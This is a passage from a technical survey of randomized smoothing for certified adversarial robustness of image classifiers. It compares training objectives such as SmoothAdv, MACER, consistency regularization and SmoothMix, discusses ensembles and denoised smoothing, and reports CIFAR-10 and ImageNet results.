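|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
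| 0.5 | 56 | 63 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 46 | 52 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 36 | 40 | 4 |
| 1.25 | 31 | 34 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 28 | 29 | 1 |

The gain still shrinks as the radius grows, but it now extends to larger radii. Self-training with more noise samples might do better still. The networks that combined both methods also used one noise sample, while those with pretraining alone used up to eight, so the small difference between these two columns doesn't show that the two sources of data are redundant.

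### Why the gain shrinks at larger radii

Larger radii require more noise, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the radius from that of the noise level. The same pretrained network appears to be the best from radius 1.0 to 1.75, since the clean accuracy and abstention rate are the same in all four rows. Its noise level must be at least 0.5, because a network at 0.25 can't certify a radius above 0.95. At radius 2.0 and above, only networks at noise level 1.0 can certify anything, and the large gains are all at smaller radii, where less noise is enough.

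This may be because heavy noise hides the details that more images would help the network learn. Telling 1,000 classes apart in 32-by-32 images is hard even without noise, and a small network may learn little from the task at a noise level of 0.5 or 1.0. Salman and colleagues don't report their networks' accuracy on ImageNet32, so this explanation remains untested.

ResNet-110 may also be too small to benefit much from more data. Extra images mainly help a network that overfits, like the wide networks of Hendrycks and colleagues, which resisted attacks on every training image. If ResNet-110 fits the CIFAR-10 training images poorly under heavy noise and attack, more images can't help much. Comparing its certified accuracy on training and test images would be a simple check, and repeating the pretraining with a larger network would be more direct.

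The fine-tuning might also be too short or too gentle at high noise levels. Salman and colleagues used 30 epochs and one learning rate throughout, so their results don't rule this out.

### Attack, noise or more data

Adversarial pretraining combines more images, more training, Gaussian noise and an attack. Measuring the attack's contribution would require pretraining a second set of networks on ImageNet32 with noise alone, then fine-tuning both sets with SmoothAdv in the same way. Salman and colleagues didn't run this comparison, and no one seems to have published it since.

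Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining without an attack gave little robustness, which is the closest evidence on the attack's effect. But their networks had no smoothing and saw no Gaussian noise, so they were comparing robust features with ordinary ones. A network pretrained with noise alone would already have learned to classify noisy images, which is what a base classifier needs to do. It might therefore get most of the seven-point gain at radius 0.25, and pretraining would take one pass per image instead of three.

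Carmon and colleagues show that more data can improve certified accuracy without training on adversarial examples. They trained wide residual networks with Gaussian noise at a level of 0.25, penalizing differences between the predictions for clean and noisy copies of an image. Adding the 500,000 pseudo-labelled images raised certified accuracy at radius 0.435 from 58.6% to 63.8%, and the gain was three to five points across the radii they tested. Pretraining with SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy by about as much at radii 0.5 and 0.75. Extra data could therefore account for much of the benefit of adversarial pretraining, although the two studies used different networks, images and training methods.

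Longer training is a weaker explanation for the results of Carmon and colleagues, because they trained their baseline with the same configuration. It could still explain the results of Salman and colleagues, whose pretrained networks processed about 26 times as many images as their ordinary SmoothAdv networks. A 2018 study of ordinary image recognition raised a similar concern when it found that networks trained from scratch for long enough caught up with pretrained ones. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to answer that study.

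Other experiments by Carmon and colleagues show which properties of the extra data matter.

- **Amount:** 100,000 unlabelled images gave roughly half the gain of 500,000, though problems with tuning made the trend hard to judge.
- **Relevance:** Noise training was more sensitive to irrelevant images than adversarial training, but both still benefited when only half the images were relevant.
- **Labels:** With the 500,000 images, 8,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images were enough to beat a network trained on all 50,000 labels without extra images. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, replacing the pseudo-labels with true labels added at most one point.

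They also tried to get more variety from the labelled images alone by using two strong augmentation methods, one of which masks out parts of the image. These methods improved ordinary accuracy but hardly improved robustness.

This sensitivity to the relevance of the extra data may explain why self-training seems to help more than pretraining in the results of Salman and colleagues. The images selected from Tiny Images were meant to resemble CIFAR-10, while most ImageNet32 classes have no counterpart in CIFAR-10. Nobody has tested this explanation directly with the same network and attack.

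### Generated images

In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) trained on a mix of real images and images produced by generative models, using the same noise-based objective as Carmon and colleagues. With 10 million generated images, certified accuracy at radius 110/255 (about 0.43) was 66.2%, which was 7.6 points above the baseline without extra images. With the 500,000 real images, it was 63.8%. The training used no attack, so the result is further evidence that more data alone improves a base classifier.

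The generated images outnumbered the real ones 20 to 1, so the two results don't show that a generated image is as useful as a real one. A generator's advantage is that it can keep producing images after the relevant photographs run out.

Sehwag and colleagues also proved a limit on how much robustness can change between generated and real images. Define a classifier's average robustness as the mean distance from an image to the nearest input that it labels wrongly. If the two datasets have the same proportions of each class, then

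$$|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)| \le \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D).$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $D$ is the real distribution and $\tilde D$ is the generated one. The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the generated images would have to move, within each class, to match the real distribution. If that distance is 0.1, a classifier's average robustness on real images is at most 0.1 lower than on generated ones.

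The theorem implies that generators work better when their output is close to the real data. In the experiments, diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, worked better than the older generative adversarial networks. The theorem doesn't apply to pretraining on ImageNet32, because it requires both datasets to have the same classes.

Later smoothing systems often get their extra data by using a vision transformer that others pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21k. That pretraining doesn't include attacks on a smoothed classifier, so it doesn't provide the missing comparison either.

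### From an L2 guarantee to an L-infinity one

An L2 certificate also protects against small changes to every colour value. If no value in an image with $d$ values changes by more than $a$, the L2 norm of the perturbation is at most $a\sqrt d$, so a certified L2 radius of $r$ guarantees an L-infinity radius of $r/\sqrt d$. On CIFAR-10, as calculated earlier, protection against changes of 2/255 requires a certified L2 radius of 0.435. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of the test images at this radius with one network. The table compares this result with earlier ones, in percent.

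| Method | Certified at 2/255 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | 68.2 | 86.2 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 63.8 | 80.7 |
| Wong and colleagues, several networks | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| Wong and colleagues, one network | 53.9 | 68.3 |
| Interval bound propagation | 50.0 | 70.2 |

Interval bound propagation calculates the range of values each layer can produce when the input changes within set limits. Its guarantees and those of Wong and colleagues hold with certainty, unlike those from smoothing. The comparison is still striking because the methods in the last three rows, unlike smoothing, target L-infinity perturbations directly.

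Salman and colleagues describe the 68.2% network only as the best of all their models at radius 0.435. It almost certainly used extra data, so its accuracy is probably not a result for SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10 alone. Without extra data, their best certified accuracy was 73% at radius 0.25 and 58% at 0.5, and a single network would have to lose very little accuracy between 0.25 and 0.435 to reach 68.2%. Salman and colleagues don't specify whether the network used pretraining, self-training or both.

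The conversion gives a weak L-infinity guarantee for larger perturbations, because the L2 ball that contains every perturbation within the L-infinity limit also contains many that change a few values by much more. Hendrycks and colleagues tested their networks at 8/255, which corresponds to an L2 radius of 1.74. At the nearest radius in the results above, 1.75, pretrained SmoothAdv certifies 25% of test images, while Hendrycks and colleagues measured 57.4% accuracy under attack.

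The required L2 radius also grows with image size. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even changing each value by at most 1/255 requires a radius of 1.52. Salman and colleagues rounded this to 1.5 and certified 38.2% of their ImageNet test images, compared with 28.6% for the noise-trained baseline.

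## Training objectives that avoid the attack

SmoothAdv searches for a damaging perturbation at every training step, and this search accounts for most of its computation. Since 2020, researchers have tried to get equally consistent votes by changing the loss. MACER and consistency regularization need no attack. The later SmoothMix and confidence-aware training still search for adversarial points but use them differently.

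All four methods draw $m$ noisy copies of each training image. Three of them use the average probability that the network assigns to each label $c$:

$$\bar F_c(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} F_c(x+\varepsilon_i).$$

### Maximizing the certified radius directly

The most direct objective is the certified radius itself, but votes have no useful gradient. In *MACER*, Zhai and colleagues put average probabilities in place of the vote shares in the radius formula:

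$$\hat R(x) = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar F_y(x)\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\max_{c\neq y}\bar F_c(x)\big)\Big).$$

The loss for an image with label $y$ is then

$$-\log \bar F_y(x) + \lambda\,\max\Big\{\frac{\gamma\sigma}{2} - \hat R(x),\; 0\Big\}\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}].$$

The first term rewards the correct label. The second applies only to images that the averaged network labels correctly, and rewards a larger radius up to a cap of $\gamma\sigma/2$. Without a cap, images with nearly unanimous votes would dominate training, because the slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ is 2.5 at a probability of 0.5 but about 2,500 at 0.9999. The default $\gamma=8$ sets the cap at 4σ, just above 3.81σ, the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 samples. At noise level 0.25, lowering the cap to σ reduced certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 43% to 26%.

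Zhai and colleagues also sharpen the probabilities in the second term, which brings them closer to votes. Salman and colleagues had warned that strong sharpening can make training unstable, but training stayed stable when only the second term was sharpened. Sharpening helped up to a point. At noise level 0.25, the average certified radius was 0.513 without sharpening, 0.556 when the network's outputs were multiplied by 16, and 0.517 when they were multiplied by 64.

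One of their control runs is also relevant to SmoothAdv. Setting $\lambda=0$ removes the radius term, leaving noise training with 16 noisy copies of each image per step. At noise level 0.5, this network had 69% clean accuracy, compared with 65% for the ordinary noise-trained network, but its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 21%, compared with 23%. Longer training may explain part of the gain in clean accuracy, but the result still supports the suspicion that extra noise samples in SmoothAdv help at small radii partly because the network sees more noisy copies.

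MACER's speed advantage over SmoothAdv depends on how many epochs it trains for. A MACER epoch took 504 seconds, a quarter of the time for SmoothAdv with ten attack steps and eight noise samples. The main MACER networks trained for 440 epochs and took 61.6 hours, while SmoothAdv trained for 150 epochs and took 82.9 hours. A 150-epoch MACER run took 21 hours and reached about the same average certified radius as SmoothAdv.

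On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the released MACER network has 34.8% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 and a smaller average certified radius than SmoothAdv at all three noise levels. *MACER* reports 38% certified accuracy at that radius and a larger average certified radius than SmoothAdv at every noise level. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, traced the discrepancy to the evaluation code, which used 500 consecutive test images.

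### Penalizing disagreement between noisy copies

Jeong and Shin start from the observation that a network whose output doesn't change under noise wins every vote, whatever its confidence. They add a penalty to ordinary noise training:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[-\log F_y(x+\varepsilon_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_c \bar F_c(x)\log F_c(x+\varepsilon_i)\Big].$$

The penalty is the cross-entropy between the average prediction and the prediction for each copy. It is lower when the copies agree and when the average is confident. For example, with two classes and two copies, the penalty is 1.20 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on the other. If the probability is 0.6 on both, the penalty falls to 0.67 and both copies are classified correctly. At 0.9 on both, it is 0.33.

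The penalty doesn't depend on the correct label, so 0.1 on both copies also gives 0.33. Only the first term keeps the predictions accurate, and the penalty outweighs it when $\lambda$ is too large. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network with $\lambda=40$ had a certified accuracy of 11.3% at every radius tested, as expected if it gave every image the same label.

Jeong and Shin argue that SmoothAdv and MACER restrict the network unnecessarily by treating probabilities as votes, which pushes the probabilities towards 1. Stability training, an earlier objective by Li, Wang and colleagues, compares the predictions for noisy copies with the prediction for the clean image, so the network must also classify clean images, which smoothing does not require. At noise level 0.5, stability training reached 23.9% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, barely more than the 22.0% from ordinary noise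 training.

Consistency regularization uses two noisy copies of each image, so it needs two forward and backward passes per image. Training took 8.7 hours, compared with 23.1 for the best SmoothAdv setting at noise level 0.5 and 14.1 for MACER. MACER also used about three times as much memory as the other two. With $\lambda=20$, consistency regularization reached 37.8% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, compared with 37.2% for that SmoothAdv network.

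### Mixing towards an adversarial point

*SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) addresses overconfident errors some distance from the training image. For a smoothed ResNet-110 at noise level 0.5, the correct label received 66% of the votes on average on clean test images. After attacks of length 5, the strongest wrong label received 82%, so the classifier was more confident in its errors than in its correct answers.

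This limits the radius at the original image. Two points with different labels can't have overlapping certified balls, so their radii can't add up to more than the distance between them. If a point at distance 2 has 90% of its votes for a wrong label, its certified radius is 0.64, so the original image's radius can't exceed 1.36.

SmoothMix lowers this confidence in three steps:

1. Start at the image $x$ and take $T$ steps of length $\alpha$ that lower $\bar F_y$, with no separate limit on the total distance. Call the end point $\tilde x$.
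2. Draw $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and ½, and set
$$x^{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)x + \lambda\tilde x, \qquad y^{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\bar F(x) + \frac{\lambda}{C},$$
where $C$ is the number of classes.
3. Train on noisy copies of both images, with the loss
$$-\log F_y(x+\varepsilon) - \eta\sum_c y^{\text{mix}}_c \log F_c(x^{\text{mix}}+\varepsilon).$$

The target becomes less certain as the image moves towards the adversarial point. With ten classes, an initial confidence of 0.9 and $\lambda=0.4$, the target for the correct label is 0.58. Training uses only the half of the path nearer to the original image, because the far end may still show an object of the original class.

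An optional version replaces $x$ in the training loss with the first point on the attack path, which adds a one-step form of SmoothAdv with almost no extra computation. At noise level 0.5, it raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 34.5% to 37.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 65.0% to 61.8%.

SmoothMix saves time by shortening the attack. With four steps and two noise samples, training took 12.5 hours, about half as long as SmoothAdv. The attack may need fewer than four steps. On MNIST, Jeong and colleagues replaced several short steps with one long step and lost very little robustness, even though one-step attacks with a large budget had failed in ordinary adversarial training.

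### Treating easy and hard images differently

Noise can hide so much of an image that the correct label is no longer recognizable. Training the network to label such a noisy copy correctly may only make it memorize the noise. When the network already labels nearly all noisy copies of an image correctly, random sampling rarely finds the few noise vectors that still cause errors.

Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, use a separate loss for each case. They draw four noisy copies and compute the share $\hat p$ that the network labels correctly. They then draw a number $K$ from the binomial distribution with four trials and success probability $\hat p$, and train only on the $K$ copies with the smallest losses (at least one):

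$$L^{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{(i)}.$$

Here $\ell_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest cross-entropy loss. When $K=4$, they add a second loss for the worst noise vector within distance $\rho$ of any of the four:

$$L = L^{\text{low}} + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[K=4]\,\max_i\max_{\|\varepsilon'-\varepsilon_i\|_2\le\rho} \mathrm{KL}\big(F(x+\varepsilon'),\,\hat y\big).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The target $\hat y$ is the vote distribution of a separate noise-trained network, so ambiguous images get softer targets. An image always gets the second loss if all four copies are classified correctly, 32% of the time if three are, and 6% of the time if two are.

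The inner maximum is an adversarial search run separately around each noise vector. Training took 25.3 hours, slightly longer than SmoothAdv. At noise level 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 38.5%.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the worst-case loss. Using the smaller ResNet-20, Jeong and colleagues measured certified accuracy at radius 1.0 of 21.3% with noise training, 34.4% after adding the worst-case loss for all images, and 36.2% with the full method. Training on the easier copies without the worst-case loss gave 20.4%. They tested on only 1,000 images, so the final gain of 1.8 points is less certain than the first gain of 13.1.

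### Whether the new objectives match SmoothAdv

At radius 1.0, all these methods do best with a noise level of 0.5. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at that noise level on the full test set, with two settings for three of the methods.

| Training method | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 |
| SmoothAdv, attack radius 1.0 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
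| SmoothAdv, attack radius 2.0 | 53.1 | 44.9 | 37.2 | 29.1 |
| MACER | 64.2 | 49.9 | 34.8 | 20.2 |
| Consistency, λ = 10 | 64.3 | 50.6 | 36.2 | 22.8 |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 59.0 | 48.7 | 37.8 | 27.0 |
| SmoothMix | 65.0 | 49.2 | 34.5 | 23.5 |
| SmoothMix with one-step attack | 61.8 | 49.5 | 37.2 | 25.7 |
| Confidence-aware training | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |

At radius 1.0, tuning matters more than the choice among the leading methods. Changing the attack radius changes SmoothAdv's result by 3.5 points, while the best settings of SmoothAdv, consistency regularization, SmoothMix and confidence-aware training are within 1.3 points of one another. The SmoothMix and confidence-aware papers both compare their methods with the weaker SmoothAdv setting at this noise level.

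Both papers also use consistency regularization with $\lambda=10$. SmoothMix's best average certified radius, 0.737, matches what Jeong and Shin had already reported with $\lambda=20$, though it appears to be an improvement when compared with the best result at $\lambda=10$, 0.720. SmoothMix still has better clean accuracy, by almost three points.

Chance can also produce differences of this size. Retraining adds random variation to the half-point that comes from the test images. Jeong and colleagues trained each method five times at noise level 0.5 and found standard deviations in the average certified radius of 0.003 for confidence-aware training, 0.006 for SmoothMix and 0.015 for SmoothAdv. The average certified radius is the area under the accuracy curve, which ends at 1.91 here, so these deviations are equivalent to shifting the whole curve by about 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 points.

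The results of 37.2% and 37.8% are therefore indistinguishable. Confidence-aware training probably beats SmoothMix, because its average certified radius over the five runs was 0.753, compared with 0.736 for SmoothMix. Its lead of 0.7 points over the stronger consistency setting could be chance, since nobody has published repeated runs for that setting.

The next table adds training time and results at the other two noise levels. Each accuracy is from the confidence-aware comparison.

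| Training method | Hours | Radius 0.5, σ = 0.25 | Radius 2.0, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 4.6 | 42.2 | 6.6 |
| SmoothAdv | 23.1 | 57.0 | 18.4 |
| MACER | 14.1 | 55.8 | 17.4 |
| Consistency | 8.7 | 58.1 | 16.6 |
| SmoothMix | 12.5 | 57.9 | 17.2 |
| Confidence-aware training | 25.3 | 58.8 | 19.3 |

Consistency regularization matches SmoothAdv at the two lower noise levels in a little over a third of the training time. At noise level 1.0, it falls 1.8 points behind at radius 2.0. Only confidence-aware training beats SmoothAdv there, and it uses an attack and saves no time. So an attack is unnecessary for robustness at moderate radii, but it still seems to help under heavy noise.

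The training times are less certain than the accuracies. Jeong and Shin report 23.1 hours for SmoothAdv with two noise samples, but the confidence-aware comparison lists the same time for four noise samples. SmoothAdv can also run with much less compute. With two attack steps and one noise sample, it needs three passes per image, close to the two that consistency regularization needs. Salman and colleagues used that setting with an attack radius of 2.0 and got 35% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 and 47% clean accuracy. Consistency regularization reached 37.8% and 59%, so its advantage is clearest when both methods use similar compute.

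This result isn't specific to ResNet-110. Jeong and Shin repeated the comparison at noise level 0.5 with two smaller networks. At radius 1.0, ResNet-20 reached 35.6% with consistency regularization, 35.1% with SmoothAdv and 32.6% with MACER. The order was the same for DenseNet-40, which connects each layer to many earlier ones. It could still differ for larger networks.

Combining the approaches adds little. When Jeong and Shin added their penalty to the best SmoothAdv settings, the average certified radius rose from 0.785 to 0.799 at noise level 1.0 but didn't improve at 0.5.

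### Averaging several base classifiers

An ensemble makes votes more consistent by averaging the outputs of several networks on each noisy copy. The theorem applies unchanged because the networks together count as one base classifier. Any of the training methods above can produce the individual networks.

A small example shows why averaging helps. Suppose there are two classes, and let the margin be the correct label's output minus the other label's. Over the noisy copies of one image, each network's margin follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A single network then labels 84% of the copies correctly, and its certified radius is exactly σ. If the margins of any two networks have correlation $r$, the average over $k$ networks still has mean 1, but its standard deviation is

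$$s = \sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{k}}.$$

The share of correct votes becomes $\Phi(1/s)$, so the radius is $\sigma/s$. The table gives this radius at a noise level of 0.5.

| Networks | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Independent networks would more than triple the radius, but networks trained on the same images tend to fail on the same noisy copies. With a correlation of 0.8, the radius can't exceed 0.56, however many networks are averaged. Averaging can't correct the prediction for an image with a negative mean margin, because it makes the ensemble predict the wrong label more consistently.

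In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth and colleagues found that ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than their strongest member. In the simple example, ten networks would give gains of that size if their correlations were between about 0.65 and 0.9. The best ensemble had an average certified radius of 0.86 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.815 for the best single network in the confidence-aware comparison.

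Computation for training and certification increases in proportion to the number of networks in the ensemble. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, ten ResNet-110 networks would need about 17 days to certify the full CIFAR-10 test set, while one needs 42 hours. It is therefore fairer to compare the ensemble with a single larger network that has the same running time than with one of its members.

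Lowering the correlation would make each additional network more useful. Diversity training aims to do this by training the members to differ. Yang, Li and colleagues developed it for certified ensembles in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (2022). In *CEAR* (2026), Sadig, Maleki and colleagues train each member with a different noise level and a different temperature, which controls how sharp its probabilities are, partly to hide useful gradients from an attacker. Members that make different mistakes could enlarge a certificate, but hiding gradients doesn't, because the certificate depends only on the votes.

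## A custom denoiser in front of a fixed classifier

The training methods described so far all change the base classifier's weights, so they can't help someone who has to keep an existing classifier. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train a denoiser to put in front of it. They give two examples of where this is useful. A company that sells image classification online may want to offer a robust version without maintaining a second model. A customer of that service may want robust predictions but can only send images and receive labels.

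Lecuyer and colleagues had already put a denoising autoencoder in front of a classifier in 2018, but they did so mainly to speed up training and fine-tuned the classifier afterwards.

### Why removing Gaussian noise is enough

Let $f$ be the existing classifier and $D$ the denoiser, which takes a noisy image and returns a cleaner one of the same size. The smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(D(x+\varepsilon)) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

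The theorem applies unchanged, because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. The certificate covers only this combination, and the original classifier is as easy to fool as before. A reviewer of the paper by Salman and colleagues wanted proof that the defence is secure against an attacker who has access to the denoiser. The theorem already provides that proof, because it covers every perturbation within the radius.

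It may seem strange that nobody has to train the denoiser to remove the attacker's perturbation $\delta$. One might expect a perfect denoiser to turn $x+\delta+\varepsilon$ into $x+\delta$, which would hand the adversarial image to the classifier intact. But the noisy copies of $x$ and of $x+\delta$ overlap so heavily that no denoiser can reliably tell them apart. At a noise level of 0.25, if the classifier correctly labels 99% of the denoised copies of $x$, then after any perturbation of length 0.25 it still correctly labels at least

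$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.99) - 1\big) \approx 0.91$$

of them. A denoiser that lets the classifier recognize the image under heavy noise therefore also protects it from small perturbations.

### Two losses for training the denoiser

The usual loss for a denoiser is the mean squared error between its output and the clean image:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|D(x+\varepsilon)-x\|_2^2.$$

Training the denoiser to minimize mean squared error requires neither labels nor a classifier, but under heavy noise it can favor outputs that are hard to classify. The denoiser with the lowest error returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. When many different images are possible, this average is blurry and may lack the edges and textures that the classifier relies on.

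The stability loss measures whether the classifier keeps its original label:

$$L_{\text{stab}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log F_{f(x)}\big(D(x+\varepsilon)\big)\big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the label the classifier gives the clean image, and $F_{f(x)}$ is the probability it assigns to this label after denoising. Training changes only the denoiser. If the classifier mistakes a clean picture of a frog for a cat, the denoiser learns to make the classifier label the denoised copies as cats too. Salman and colleagues also trained with the true labels, which worked about equally well.

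They combined the two losses by training with the mean squared error for 90 epochs and then fine-tuning with the stability loss for 20. On CIFAR-10, however, training with the stability loss alone for 600 epochs gave higher certified accuracy than the combination or the mean squared error alone, though it left strange artefacts in the images. In ImageNet examples, fine-tuning with the stability loss also made the denoised images look worse but produced more certificates, since only the classifier has to recognize the images.

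Leaving the classifier alone doesn't necessarily save computing time. On one graphics card, the smallest CIFAR-10 denoiser took 0.8 hours to train with the mean squared error, 1.1 hours with the combination and 9.8 hours with the stability loss alone. Training a whole ResNet-110 with noise took 4.6 hours in the comparison of training objectives above, though perhaps on different hardware.

### White-box and black-box access

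To reduce the stability loss, the training algorithm has to compute how each pixel of the denoised image affects the classifier's output. In the white-box setting, the defender, like the company in the example, has the classifier's weights and can compute this gradient by backpropagating through the network.

Its customer is in the black-box setting and can't compute the gradient, so Salman and colleagues replace the hidden classifier with surrogates, which are other classifiers whose weights the defender has. They train the denoiser to preserve the surrogates' labels and hope that it will also work for the hidden classifier. For a hidden ResNet-110, they use 14 standard CIFAR-10 classifiers with different architectures as surrogates.

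A denoiser trained only with the stability loss needed many surrogate classifiers, especially under heavy noise. One surrogate was enough when training began with mean squared error. That first stage probably keeps the output close to a natural image, which any classifier can handle, while the stability loss alone can produce patterns that work only for the classifier used in training.

The experiment makes the black-box setting easier than it might be in practice, because the surrogates were trained on the same task as the hidden classifier. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, object that a defender may not know enough to choose a suitable surrogate, such as when the hidden classifier is part of a medical system.

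### The denoising networks

Salman and colleagues used two published architectures. *Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2016) introduced DnCNN, which has 17 convolutional layers, most with 64 filters. The network predicts the noise and subtracts it from the input, which is easier than producing the clean image because the input already contains most of it. For colour images, DnCNN has about 0.56 million parameters, a third as many as ResNet-110. A wider version has 128 filters per layer.

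The other architecture is *MemNet* (Tai, Yang and colleagues, 2017). It has 80 layers but only about 0.68 million parameters, because it applies the same weights repeatedly within each block. It also passes each block's output to all later blocks, so that fine detail from the early layers isn't lost.

Both networks were designed for much milder noise than smoothing requires. DnCNN's depth was chosen for a noise level of 25 out of 255, or about 0.1, and MemNet was tested at levels up to 70 out of 255, or 0.27. Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each of the noise levels 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and used each one for certification at the level it was trained on. They don't claim to have picked the best denoisers available.

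### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows certified accuracy in percent for ResNet-110, with the clean accuracy of the same smoothed classifier in parentheses. Each entry is the best result over all noise levels and denoisers.

| Base classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no denoiser | 7 (10) | 3 (9) | 0 (9) | 0 (16) |
| Standard, black-box denoiser | 45 (81) | 20 (68) | 15 (21) | 13 (21) |
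| Standard, white-box denoiser | 56 (72) | 41 (62) | 28 (62) | 19 (44) |
| Noise-trained | 59 (77) | 45 (77) | 31 (65) | 21 (65) |

The white-box denoisers are within two to four points of noise training at every radius. The black-box ones do reasonably well at radius 0.25, but not at larger radii. At radius 1.0, the black-box result is 13%, barely above the 10% that a classifier would get by ignoring the image, and even the clean accuracy is only 21%.

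The noise-trained figures differ by a point or two from those of Cohen and colleagues, probably because the evaluations differed. Salman and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000, which makes the certified radii somewhat smaller. Their released code certifies every twentieth test image, 500 in all, so each accuracy has a standard error of about two points. The denoisers trail the noise-trained classifiers by two to four points, which could be chance at any one radius, but they trail at all four, even though their architectures and training settings were chosen by a search.

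Zhang, Yao and colleagues found a wider gap when they repeated the comparison at a single noise level, apparently 0.25. The white-box denoiser reached 51.7% at radius 0.25 and 30.2% at 0.5, while noise training reached 60.6% and 41.2%. Choosing the best noise level at each radius may have made this gap look smaller in the original results.

### Learning from queries alone

Zhang, Yao and colleagues also removed the need for surrogates. One can estimate a hidden classifier's gradient by changing each input value slightly in turn and measuring how the loss changes. This takes more than 3,000 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. Using 192 random directions instead required far fewer queries, but the estimates were so noisy that certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell to 5.1%.

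They solved this by putting an autoencoder between the denoiser and the classifier. Its encoder compresses the denoised image to 192 numbers, and its decoder turns them back into an image. The decoder counts as part of the black box, so the defender has to test only 192 values. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 35.5%, compared with 30.2% for the white-box denoiser without an autoencoder. Adding the autoencoder in the white-box setting raised accuracy to 38.5%, so better gradient estimates explain only part of its benefit.

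Training still takes nearly 10 million queries per epoch (193 for each of the 50,000 training images), and it lasted 600 epochs. That is possible when the "black box" runs on the defender's own computer, but hardly with a service that charges for each query. *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (2023) continues this line of work with a different denoising network.

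### A test on commercial services

Salman and colleagues tested their surrogate-trained denoisers on the image classification services of Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. They took each service's most confident label as its prediction and ran certification on 100 ImageNet images, using 100 noisy copies of each. Denoising raised certified accuracy on all four services, and fine-tuning with the stability loss generally helped even though the surrogates were unrelated to the services' hidden models.

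The query budget kept the radii small. With 100 noisy copies per image and a noise level of 0.25, no image can get a radius above 0.38. Using 1,000 copies on Azure raised certified accuracy but took ten times as many queries. A certificate also holds only for the classifier that was queried, so it would no longer apply if the company updated its model.

### Why noise training did better

A network trained on noisy images can adapt all its layers to them. A fixed classifier receives only the denoiser's output, and it wasn't trained on blurred images or artefacts. It also can't recover details that the denoiser has removed.

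The ImageNet results suggest that the denoiser limited certified accuracy. At radius 0.5, white-box denoising trailed noise training by 7 points with ResNet-18, 12 with ResNet-34 and 19 with ResNet-50. A larger classifier can use its extra capacity to handle the noise if it is trained on noisy images, but in denoised smoothing the denoiser stayed the same size, and certified accuracy rose only from 29% to 33% between the smallest and largest classifiers.

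Training each denoiser on one noise level also seems to have been a mistake. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) trained the same denoising network on different ranges of noise and measured how accurately a fixed classifier labelled the denoised images. Training on other noise levels improved accuracy even on images with a noise level of 0.5, from 60.1% when the denoiser had trained only on that level to 68.1% when it had also trained on 0.25 and 1.0, and to 72.3% with the full range.

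### Learned score functions and later denoisers

Lee (2021), in *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function*, replaced the separate denoisers with one network for all noise levels. The network estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log density $p_\sigma$ of noisy images and points towards more probable ones. A single step then removes the noise:

$$D(y) = y + \sigma^2\,\nabla_y \log p_\sigma(y).$$

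With the exact score, this denoiser minimizes the mean squared error. Lee's gains therefore come from a better network and more varied training noise rather than a different objective. In a direct test, training one score network on many noise levels worked better than training a separate network for each level.

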